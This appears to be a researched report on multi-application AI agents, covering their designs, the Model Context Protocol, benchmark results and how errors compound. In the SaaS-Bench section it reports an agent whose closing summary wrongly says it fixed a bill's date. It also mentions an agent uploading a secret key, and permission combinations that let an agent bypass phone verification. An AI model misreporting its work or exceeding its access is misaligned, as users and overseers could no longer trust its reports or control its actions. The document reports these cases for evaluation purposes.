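# AI agents that work across several applications and devices: reliability and security

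## How one agent operates several applications and devices

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes some software, chooses an action and carries it out. Zhang, Li and colleagues observed in *UFO3* (2025) that most agents researchers had built by late 2025 stayed inside one browser tab, one desktop or one phone app. A year later, several companies offer agents that can read a message in one program, change a file in a second and submit a form in a third for a single request.

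Each of those programs keeps its own state (the data it holds at a given moment) and has its own rules for access. The line between two programs is called an application boundary. Similar boundaries separate devices and online services.

An ordinary expense claim can involve several applications and more than one device. Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim back a taxi fare. The receipt is a photo on her phone, and she tracks her travel costs in a spreadsheet on her laptop. The claim form is on the company website, which accepts a claim only with a verification code sent to her phone by text message. The finance department sent the rules by email.

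| Place | What the agent needs there | What must hold at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Receipt photo, verification code | The photo is still there, unaltered |
| Laptop | Expense spreadsheet | One new row gives the date and amount on the receipt |
| Company website | Claim form | The site holds one submitted claim, for the same amount, with the receipt attached |
| Email | The finance department's rules | The claim obeys the rules in force that day |

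Researchers already give agents tasks that span several applications and devices. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (MAI-UI Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes an agent that finds receipts in a phone's photo gallery, moves them to a computer, renames them by date and builds an expense spreadsheet. A task in *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to read a verification code on one phone and a contact on another, then fill in and submit a form in a desktop browser.

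### The loop and the three ways of acting

In January 2025, OpenAI gave an early description of the loop for its Computer-Using Agent model. The model clicks, scrolls or types until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user. It asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as entering login details. Later agents keep this loop and add more ways to act.

*Adaptive Cross-Device Execution through Stateful Control* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three modalities, or ways an agent can act on a device. An agent using the graphical user interface (GUI) receives a screenshot and responds with clicks at given coordinates, drags and typed text. An agent using the command-line interface (CLI) sends a text command to the operating system and gets back the printed output and a code that indicates success or failure. An agent using an application programming interface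 (API) sends a structured request, with named arguments, directly to an application or service.

Alibaba's agent combines all three. Its observation at each step has separate slots for a screenshot, command output and API responses, and any slot the task doesn't need stays empty. The agent can also stop to ask the user for missing information or for approval of a payment. One pass of the model may produce a batch of actions, which the system executes in order. In computer-use tasks, over 40% of the model's outputs were batches. Batching saves time, but the model doesn't see the screen again until the batch is finished, so it suits only operations whose results the agent can predict.

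An agent can use the GUI to operate almost any application that a person can, but simple structured work may take long sequences of clicks. A single command can rename two hundred files, but the command line is a poor tool for reading a badly lit photo, and many services offer no programmatic access. For the expense claim, an agent would probably look at the receipt through the GUI, add the spreadsheet row with a command and return to the GUI for the web form. Interfaces on the same device may also have different permissions, so an agent may be able to make a change through the GUI but not from the command line.

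### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to data sources and tools. Without a common standard, developers would have to write a separate integration for every pairing of an agent with a service. Anthropic compares MCP to a USB-C port, which connects many kinds of devices through one kind of socket. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits.

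The protocol divides the work between a host, its clients and servers. The host is the program that coordinates the model, such as a chat application. It keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and decides which information goes where. For each server connection, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server. A server wraps a service, such as a mailbox, and offers its functions to the model as tools. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server should receive only the context it needs and should be unable to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

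If the employee's mailbox and the claims website both had MCP servers, neither server would have access to the other's data. This isolation protects her data, but it also means that only the host, and the model inside it, would have both the emailed spending limit and the amount on the form.

The July 2026 version of the protocol goes further in the same direction by removing the session that earlier versions kept open between client and server. Each request is now self-contained and carries its own protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. To call a search tool, for example, the client sends the method name, the tool name and the search words, and any copy of the server can answer. A server that must keep information between calls gives the model a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. If the claims server created a draft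 claim, the model would have to keep the draft's handle until the claim was submitted.

The maintainers found that explicit handles work better than session state hidden in the connection, because a handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. But if the model drops a handle or confuses it with another, it loses access to the work that the handle identifies.

When a tool needs confirmation or another answer from the user partway through a call, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

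### Joint state, partial views and two-part actions

Researchers model cross-device work using a joint state, which combines the states of all the devices at a given moment. The agent gets only a partial view of each device, perhaps the current screen but not the files behind it. It uses these views, the user's goal and its own record of earlier steps to choose a device and an operation to perform there. The operation changes the joint state, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a program checks the final states and counts the task as done only if every required condition holds.

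Li and colleagues write this down as follows, here in slightly simplified notation. The devices are $d_1, \ldots, d_n$, and device $d_i$ has state $s_i^t$ at step $t$. The joint state is

$$s^t = (s_1^t, \ldots, s_n^t).$$

The agent receives the observation $O^t$, which contains for each device its name, its type and the visible part of its state. Given the goal $g$ and the history $H^t$ of past observations, actions and results, the agent's policy $\pi$ selects a target device and an action together:

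$$(d_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, O^t, H^t).$$

The environment then moves to a new joint state, $s^{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s^t, d_t, a_t)$. After the last step $T$, a verifier $\mathcal{V}$ examines the final state and any outputs $Z^T$, such as files the agent has made:

$$(y, \rho) = \mathcal{V}(s^T, Z^T), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}, \quad \rho \in [0,1].$$

Here $y$ is strict success, which equals 1 only if all the required conditions hold, and $\rho$ is a partial score built from the separate conditions. The devices are Android phones, Linux computers and simulated smart homes, but $d_i$ could also stand for an application or an online service.

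In the expense claim, $d_1$ is the phone, $d_2$ the laptop, $d_3$ the website and $d_4$ the mailbox. The agent reads the fare on the phone at step 2 and types it into the form at step 9. By then the phone may show a different screen, in which case the fare is absent from $O^9$ and remains only in the history. An action can also have effects beyond its target. For example, when the agent presses the button on $d_3$ that requests a verification code, a text message changes the state of $d_1$. If the verifier gives equal weight to four conditions (a correct spreadsheet row, an attached receipt, the right amount on the form and a submitted claim), an agent that does everything except press "submit" gets $\rho = 0.75$ and $y = 0$.

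In the smart-home part of *DevicesWorld*, the automatic observation leaves out most information about the state of devices such as heaters and lamps, so the agent has to query them explicitly. In the equations, the state changes only when the agent acts, but a real finance department may send out new rules while the agent is still filling in the form.

### One model that sees every device

The most direct design follows the equations almost literally. A single model, the primary agent, receives observations from all the devices, makes the plan and chooses each action. Yao and colleagues put two earlier research systems, CRAB and TopoClaw, in this category. In the expense claim, the system would collect the current views of the phone, laptop, website and mailbox and give them to the model. The model would return a pair, for example "phone" and "open the photo gallery". A controller would check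 that the phone supports this action and send it there. The system would then collect new views and call the model again.

The advantage of using one model is that it can compare the receipt, the rules and the form directly. But the same model must also deal with every pop-up and misplaced click on every device while keeping track of the whole claim, and in the basic form of the loop it acts on one device at a time.

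A single agent can also work with a narrower view and without controlling every click. *Unified Agent* (2026) describes one that receives a single observation from one device's camera at each moment. It cannot see the whole room or replay earlier observations, so it carries forward a compact summary of the evidence. The agent states in ordinary language which devices should respond and what they should do, and each device carries out its instruction using its manufacturer's controls. The agent can also decide that no device should act.

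### An orchestrator with device agents

The other main design separates the planning from the clicking. An orchestrator plans the whole task and assigns pieces of it to particular devices, where local agents do the work. Microsoft's UFO3 is a detailed example, with device agents for Windows, Linux and Android. Zhang and colleagues describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. A planner, which is itself a language model, receives the request and a register of the connected devices with their capabilities. It writes a task graph, a set of subtasks joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each subtask names a device, describes the job in plain language and lists the subtasks that must come first.
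2. A scheduler looks for subtasks whose prerequisites are complete and sends them out, several at once where the graph allows it.
3. On each device a local agent performs its subtask with the tools available there and reports a result or a failure.
4. Each report prompts the planner to reconsider. It may add, remove or rewrite subtasks that have not yet started. During the edit the scheduler holds back new assignments, so that no device starts work from an outdated plan, while subtasks already under way continue. The scheduler then merges the edits with any reports that came in meanwhile.
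5. The cycle ends when no work remains or when the planner finds that the goal is out of reach.

An arrow can mean that one subtask waits for another to finish, whatever the outcome, that it starts only if the other succeeds, or that it depends on a condition the system tests at run time. For the expense claim, the phone agent could read the receipt while another agent looks up the rules in the mailbox, since neither needs the other's result. The "submit the form" subtask would wait for both to succeed. On 55 test tasks, UFO3 ran an average of 1.72 subtasks at once and took 31% less time than a version that ran them one by one. The test machines were a Windows desktop and four Linux computers, so these figures do not cover a handover from a phone.

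The planner in this scheme relies on the agents' reports. If the phone agent misreads a $43 fare as $48 and reports success, the task graph does not show the error, and every later subtask that uses the fare will have the wrong number.

The Alibaba system described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives its planner more of the raw screen content. The system first lists the available devices, applications and displays, then labels each screenshot with its source and combines the screenshots into one view for the planner. A shared record holds the instruction, recent observations, files and subtask results, and an update from the phone changes only the phone's part of that record. The planner splits the goal into subtasks, assigning those that depend on looking at a screen to Qwen-UI-Agent and the rest to search, file, command and API tools. It can revise the remaining steps as results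 come back.

A phone normally has one screen, and its owner wants to use it, so the Alibaba team gave the agent virtual screens, which are extra displays that exist only in software. A display manager opens each app the agent needs on its own virtual screen, takes screenshots of that screen and directs the agent's taps to it. Several copies of the agent can then work in different apps on one phone while the owner uses the physical display. Their taps stay separate, but the agent and the owner still share the same accounts and files. For example, the employee could delete the receipt photo from her gallery when the agent is about to attach it.

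Some evidence suggests that dividing the work helps. When Yao and colleagues ran several systems on the same cross-device tasks, a version of UFO3 with all three modalities completed more of them perfectly than CRAB or TopoClaw. But the systems differ in many other ways, so the result does not show how much the orchestrator contributed.

### Products in late 2026

Most commercial agents in autumn 2026 run on a computer that the vendor provides. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its personal agent Muse has a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser, works across the apps a person uses daily and has as much access as that person chooses to give. At the September launch, Meta (2026) said that the machine holds both the agent and the person's data, and that people message the agent in the Muse app or WhatsApp.

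OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, on September 29. Each has a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and the user can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Anthropic's Claude Duet also keeps working while its user is offline (Bonggolto, October 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Duet wants to do your job while you're offline*).

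Other agents are more closely tied to the user's own devices. *OpenClaw lands on Android and iOS* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, got phone apps in June that pair with a gateway users host themselves. Apple has no such product yet, but job listings show that it is developing an agent for device control, apps and browsing, according to The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026).

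Where the agent runs affects a task like the expense claim. An agent in the cloud adds another machine to the joint state, and it can use the receipt only if the photo leaves the phone, either through a connected app or because the employee sends it. An agent that controls the phone can open the gallery directly, but it may also be able to open anything else on the phone.

### Why the boundary matters

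A developer can enforce consistency within a single application. A spreadsheet recalculates its totals whenever a cell changes. A well-built claims website rejects a form with no amount, refuses to accept the same claim twice and shows employees only their own records. These rules apply only within each program. The website's developer cannot compare the amount on the form with a photo on the employee's phone, and the spreadsheet does not update when the finance department lowers a limit by email.

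Every application can work correctly while the claim is wrong. The spreadsheet and the website both accept 48 dollars as a valid number, but the receipt shows 43. Li and colleagues point out more generally that a missing output, an output in the wrong place or a mismatch between two devices is enough to fail the entire task. The agent therefore has to keep track of all the conditions, and the success of its latest step is weak evidence that it has finished.

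The same gap exists for access. The employee has good reason to let an agent read her text messages, where the code arrives, and to let it submit web forms. Each permission makes sense to the company that administers it. But together they let the agent pass a security check that the website's designers meant for a person holding the phone, and usually neither company reviews the combination. The rules in the mailbox add another difficulty, because the agent must take guidance from one finance department email in an inbox that any stranger can write to.

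Existing designs close part of this gap. UFO3 verifies that its task graph has no loops and that each subtask is assigned to a single device, but these checks cover only the plan's structure, so a claim for the wrong amount would still pass. MCP makes the host responsible for security policy and for whatever moves between servers, so protection depends on how well the developer builds the host. Some specialists do not yet trust the result. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but gives no commercial agent access to his email, bank details or health records, because someone could exploit the agent or it could exceed its instructions.

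## How often agents complete tasks that span applications

The best agents tested on cross-application tasks in 2026 typically met at least half of a task's conditions, but met all of them in only a minority of tasks. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure) usually report both figures, but companies announcing a new model often quote only the higher one.

### Strict success and partial score

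Strict success is a conjunction of conditions in different places, so a single false one makes it 0, while the partial score gives credit for each condition separately. Let $c_j$ equal 1 if condition $j$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the weight that the test's designers give it. With $m$ conditions, strict success $y$ and the partial score $\rho$ are

$$y = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m, \qquad \rho = \frac{w_1 c_1 + \cdots + w_m c_m}{w_1 + \cdots + w_m}.$$

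Suppose the checker for the taxi claim tests six equally weighted conditions: the photo is still on the phone, the spreadsheet has one new row with the right date and amount, the form has the right amount, the receipt is attached, the website has exactly one submitted claim, and that claim has the cost code from the finance department's latest email. Strict success is 0 in all of the following runs.

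| What the agent does | Conditions that fail | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads $43 as $48 and enters $48 in both places | Spreadsheet row, amount on the form | 0.67 |
| Uses last year's cost code | Cost code | 0.83 |
| Submits a correct claim, then deletes the photo | Photo on the phone | 0.83 |
| Nothing | All except the photo | 0.17 |

The partial score treats the old cost code and the deleted photo as equally serious errors, although the finance department can send a claim back for correction and the employee may have no other copy of the photo. It also gives a sixth of the marks to an agent that does nothing, because the photo was already there. Strict success gives the same score to an agent that narrowly fails and one that never starts. It is still the better measure for someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result, while the partial score is more useful to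 someone who will review the work, provided they can find the part that is wrong.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, describe a real run much like the taxi claim. The agent had to approve an expense claim in a personnel system, record the vendor, bill and payment in an accounting program, and log the finished job in a customer database. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of 20 points but failed the task. It failed two checks, and the researchers trace one of them to a real mistake, which was that the bill was dated March 19 instead of March 20. The agent noticed the wrong date at step 124 and clicked to edit the bill, but moved on to the payment without checking that the date had changed. In its closing summary, it said the bill was dated March 20.

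### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

The best-known test of agents on desktop computers is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real operating systems. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the test appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and agents about 12%. Agents have since caught up. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which tracks results on a corrected version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and an agent framework (a model with extra software around it) at 90.2%.

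But OSWorld tasks involve few programs and take a person a median of about two minutes, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle work such as the expense claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a successor in June with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications or services, compared with 1.35 in the original, counting both those a task requires and any others that agents chose to use. Almost two thirds of the tasks require at least two.

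The designers built 31 websites for the test, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, and run them on their own machines so that every agent starts from the same state. One reimbursement task uses many of these sites. The agent has to follow a policy guide, fill in a claim on an old-fashioned portal, find receipts in the mailbox, match them to bank charges and get the employee's details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The evidence also has an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting the claim.

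Another language model plays the user in these tasks and answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks when it should, and only ten include messages that change the situation while the agent works, so neither kind of task has much effect on the overall score.

After the agent finishes, a program checks the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. Most checks inspect files and records directly. A language model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed each task to confirm that it could be solved, and the designers also studied agents' runs for correct solutions that the checker rejected and shortcuts that earned credit.

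The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks under strict scoring and had a partial score of 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% strict and 49.5% partial, and the weakest model tested, Qwen 3.7-Plus, scored 2.8% and 21.5%. GPT-5.5 came within about five points of Opus 4.8 on the partial score with roughly a sixth of the output, so Opus 4.8's additional computation seems to have gone mostly into finishing tasks. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, compared with $26 for GPT-5.5.

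Even a strict measure of success covers only the conditions that someone specified. In one run, an agent uploaded a code repository as asked, including a file that contained a secret access key. OSWorld 2.0 checks for such side effects separately, on a subset of its tasks.

### Scores from June to December 2026

Models have improved considerably since June, but the published scores come from several versions of the test. Steel.dev, which collects them, notes that the August release changed both tasks and grading. The main results on its list in late November were these:

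| Model | Strict | Partial | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release, Meta's own control software |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not published | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |
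| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |

The list had no score for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, or the Carbon and Neon versions of Gemini 4. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the benchmark's official ranking had not changed between June 25 and early September, so there is no neutral table comparing the newest models.

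Some comparisons are still fair. Snorkel AI ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under the same limit of 500 steps, and Opus 5 scored about four points higher on strict success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares three models on the offline subset, which contains the tasks that work without internet access. The partial scores are 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored two or three points higher on this subset than in Snorkel's runs, so the subset may be slightly easier. Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon is even less comparable, because it is the best of three runs.

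Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest scores, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for that run. The scores of two older models give a rough idea of the effect. Anthropic had earlier reported partial scores of 66.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5. In its release table for Fable 5.1, as Tabbit reproduces it, they have 72.9% and 75.4%. If the changes account for the rise and helped Fable 5.1 equally, its partial score under the earlier settings would be between 71% and 73%, close to its competitors' scores. No similar pair of figures exists for strict success, so Fable 5.1's 41.7% can't be adjusted the same way.

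Without those modifications, the highest strict score is Muse Spark's 32.0%, and Snorkel's figure for Opus 5 is almost the same. The best agents completed about a fifth of the tasks in June and just under a third by autumn, although differences between the releases make the comparison inexact.

The partial score is a poor substitute when the strict score is missing. Simular's agent, Sai, has a higher partial score than Snorkel's figure for Opus 5 (73.0% against 68.3%) but completed fewer tasks (28.3% against 31.4%). GPT-6 Astra's strict score could therefore plausibly fall within a wide range.

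### WindowsWorld and SaaS-Bench

Two other benchmarks focus on tasks that span applications. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 181 tasks in 17 Windows programs, such as Excel, Word and the Thunderbird mail program. A language model drafted the tasks around 16 occupations, and people reviewed them. About 78% of the tasks need more than one application. In a typical task, the agent must crop an image to a square in Paint and email it to a given address. Some tasks are impossible by design, for example because a file doesn't exist, and the agent should report that.

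The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 20.4% of all tasks. The paper's summary gives "< 21%" as the success rate on multi-application tasks, but the 20.4% also includes single-application and impossible tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 35.9% of the single-application tasks, 17.5% of those that use several applications in sequence, and 14.0% of those that also require a decision along the way. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had success rates close to zero overall.

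These models all date from September to December 2025, and the test conditions held them back. The agents had only 15 steps for single-application tasks and 25 or 40 for longer ones, while an expert would need an average of at least 10, 18 and 28 actions, respectively. Such limits can greatly affect scores. On OSWorld 2.0, Yutori lists a partial score of 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500.

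The step limit does not fully explain these results. With the same limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified but almost none of the single-application tasks in WindowsWorld. The way WindowsWorld connects the model to the computer may partly explain the gap. Windows' Chinese input system sometimes intercepted the agents' keystrokes and garbled what they typed. Switching from Chinese to English instructions raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 17.1% to 20.0% when it worked from screenshots alone. WindowsWorld is therefore better evidence about the difference between kinds of task than about how capable the models were.

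SaaS-Bench covers office work done in a browser. Its 106 tasks use 23 real, open-source business systems for work such as accounting, healthcare administration and project management. All but seven tasks involve at least two applications, and half involve exactly three. The testers restore the systems to the same starting state before each run.

Shi and colleagues tested 14 models in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 shared the highest strict score, 3.8%, or four of 106 tasks. With so few successes, the models' ranking by strict score means little. Opus 4.7 also had the best partial score, 43.9%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. Newer models have replaced all three. The agents could use only the web pages, with no commands or programmatic access, so the results may understate what an agent with connectors could do on the same systems.

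Most failed checks concerned a record or file that the agent had never created. Near misses like the wrongly dated bill were less common. Giving four of the models three attempts and keeping the best raised their partial scores by about eight points, so part of the failure was inconsistency between runs.

A single mistake can also lower the partial score substantially. In one task, Opus 4.6 had to record a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program, then add invoices, a payment and a journal entry. It also entered the contact person's name, and the program created an individual customer, Elena Vasquez, with the company listed only as a detail. The agent attached all the later records to her. A balance report then showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. The checker found no customer named Arcturus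 Digital, and four later checks that depended on that customer also failed. The agent lost 10 of the 33 points, although the customer check was worth only one.

### Crossing applications or doing longer work

Agents succeed less often as the number of applications in a task rises. Cristescu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, OfficeBench, on which GPT-4o completed 64.5% of single-application tasks and 21.4% of those with three applications. The average score on SaaS-Bench also declines from one application to three. These declines alone don't show that moving between applications causes the failures.

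But tasks with more applications are usually longer and have more conditions to meet. Shi and colleagues found that the numbers of applications, steps and checkpoints rise together in SaaS-Bench. The average score fell from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those that took the most steps, and from 65% on tasks with six checkpoints or fewer to 27% on tasks with 18 or more. Even a small chance of failing each condition makes a task with many conditions hard to complete. Counting applications alone therefore can't show how much of the difficulty, if any, comes from moving between them.

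Agents' success rates can fall sharply on longer tasks even when all the work stays on one platform. WorkArena++ tests agents on ServiceNow, a business platform. Cristescu and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 42.7% of its elementary tasks, such as filling in a form, but only 3% of tasks that combine several such operations and none of the most realistic ones. People completed 93.9%.

In OSWorld 2.0, completion rates also fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while none of the plotted models completed a task that takes longer than about 163 minutes. Length doesn't fully explain the difficulty here either, since 44% of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour were still hard for the agents, often because they required a quick reaction to a moving screen or a visual check of the result.

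WindowsWorld comes closest to a fair test of how working across applications affects success, which would compare tasks of equal length. Li and colleagues selected single-application and multi-application tasks that require a minimum of about 11 actions on average (10.92 and 11.26). The success rate was 46.2% within one application and 14.3% across several. The share of intermediate checkpoints met also fell, from 65.7% to 35.1%.

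This large difference supports the idea that switching applications adds its own difficulty. The difficulty may come from errors like one recorded failure, in which an agent copied data from Excel to put into Word, failed to switch windows, and pasted the data back into the spreadsheet.

Still, this is one comparison, and the models are now a year old. The percentages are consistent with groups as small as 13 and 7 tasks, in which two or three different outcomes would change the conclusion. Tasks that take the same number of actions also aren't necessarily equally hard. Formatting a file in a code editor and emailing a cropped picture involve different skills, and a multi-application task may include a program that the agent handles badly. A stronger experiment would have agents perform the same operations on the same data twice, once in a single program and once split between two.

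The evidence so far suggests that agents become less reliable both when tasks are longer and when they cross applications, with far more support for the effect of length. If length is the main problem, keeping an agent to one application gains little, because an agent that spends two hours in one accounting program is as unreliable as one that spends the same time moving between four. Developers could gain more from better handovers if crossing is the main problem, for example by passing a fare from one program to the next as structured data so that the agent doesn't have to read it off a screen and retype it.

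### Wrong verdicts

Benchmarks sometimes record a failure when the agent did not fail. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed. Two language models reviewed every run from its screenshots and logs. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

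Reviewers judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs the agent had met the request but the checker rejected the result, often because the agent had reached the goal in an unforeseen way. In seven more, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, asked about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. For OSWorld-Verified alone, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong. The four sets of reviewers differed on the 104 runs they shared, with estimates of the proportion of wrong verdicts ranging from 7.7% to 20.2%.

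*VeriCUA* (2026) provides similar evidence, using a checker that explores the software after a run to find out whether the task was done. In one experiment on OSWorld, this checker passed 28 runs that the official checker had marked as failures, and the official verdict was wrong in about 18 of them.

The effect on a published score depends on how many failures there are to correct. Let $s$ be the strict score, $e$ the share of failures that should have been successes, and $b$ the share that come from broken tasks, which a fair test would leave out. The corrected score is

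$$s' = \frac{s + e(1-s)}{1 - b(1-s)}.$$

Adjusting for the OSWorld-Verified error rates raises Opus 4.8's score there from 83.5% to about 86%. The sample did not include OSWorld 2.0, WindowsWorld or SaaS-Bench. If the average error rates applied to them, a score of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 would rise to about 30%, and 3.8% on SaaS-Bench to about 15%.

Those last two figures are probably too high. Agents left many conditions unmet on these harder tests, so a larger share of the recorded failures is likely to be genuine. But a task with 27 checkpoints has more chances for a faulty check to fail an otherwise perfect run, which lowers the strict success rate far more than the partial score. Wrong verdicts could therefore explain several points of the 34-point gap between the two scores on OSWorld 2.0, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

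Dong and colleagues did not examine any runs that the benchmarks had marked as successes, so their audit does not show how many of those runs had actually failed. Such errors do occur in WindowsWorld, where the language model that judges the runs sometimes passed a failed run because an action appeared to have worked while another window hid the actual result.

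## How errors compound over a long task

A small chance of error at each step can make a long task very likely to fail. The standard argument for this has four premises:

1. The task takes $n$ steps.
2. Each step succeeds with the same probability $p$.
3. Failures are independent, so an error at one step makes later errors neither more nor less likely.
4. The agent never repairs an error, and a single error ruins the task.

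If a task requires all $n$ of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task only 4% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same premises to calculate the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate $s$:

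$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with $p = 0.99$ can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one with $p = 0.999$ can complete about 693. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long ones.

### Testing the formula on OSWorld

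Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where a task takes about 30 steps. If the formula holds, $p$ is $0.835^{1/30}$, or about 0.994. With this value of $p$, the formula predicts a success rate of about 15% on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks took an average of 318 tool calls. The observed rate was 20.6%.

The match looks good but proves little. The 318 calls come from a sister model, Claude Opus 4.7, acting one call at a time. *OSWORLD 2.0* also gives counts for Opus 4.8 itself, and they lead to very different predictions:

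| What counts as a step | Average per task | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's tool calls, made singly | 190.5 | 32% | 18.5% |
| Opus 4.8's tool calls, made in batches | 481.8 | 6% | 20.6% |
| Opus 4.8's rounds of observing and acting, with batches | 103 | 54% | 20.6% |

The two sets also contain different kinds of tasks. A task in which a new email changes the requirements halfway through probably has a different error rate per step from one that involves changing a single setting.

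Using an average length can also make the predicted success rate too low. Suppose half the tasks took 100 steps and the other half 536, for the same average of 318. With $p = 0.994$, the predicted success rate would be 29% instead of 15%, because agents would complete more than half of the short tasks.

### How much repair helps

Agents do repair some of their errors. If an agent detects and repairs a share $r$ of them, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the task succeeds with probability

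$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n.$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ and corrects a share $r = 0.9$ of its errors, one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. It then completes 73% of 318-step tasks. Without correction, it would complete 4%. Making a tenth as many errors would improve the completion rate by the same amount.

An estimate of per-step accuracy $p$ based on final scores already includes the effect of repairs. For example, if Opus 4.8 repaired half its errors on OSWorld-Verified, its per-step accuracy before repair was about 0.988, not the 0.994 estimated from final scores.

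In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from errors without help. They collected 1,259 runs and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the annotations, and three researchers checked them. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on OSWorld tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. The typical recovery took two or three steps, but one took 78.

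The recovery rate on OSWorld tasks was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was still about 20 points when the researchers compared the two models on the same tasks. At Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate, an agent with a $p = 0.99$ chance of getting each step right would complete about 34% of 318-step tasks. Current models may recover more often, but the study didn't include them.

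The completion rates in the same study support part of the fourth premise. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every identified error, but only 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repairing only some of the errors therefore seems to gain little. But about a fifth of the runs with an unrepaired error still succeeded, so an unrepaired error doesn't always make a task fail.

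On OSWorld 2.0, every model the designers analysed spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair combined, which they see as a major weakness. But the figure could also be low because repairs are quick. An agent that makes an error every 75 steps and fixes it in two would spend less than 3% of its steps on repair. Runs in which an agent noticed a problem and still left it, as with the wrongly dated bill in SaaS-Bench, are stronger evidence of a weakness.

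### Errors that depend on one another

The formula can be too pessimistic because errors are often related. Suppose an agent has an accuracy of 0.998 per step on half its tasks and 0.982 on the other half, perhaps because those use a calendar menu that it handles badly. Its average accuracy is 0.99, for which the formula gives a 4% completion rate on 318-step tasks. The agent would actually complete 27%, because most of its errors occur in tasks that were likely to fail anyway.

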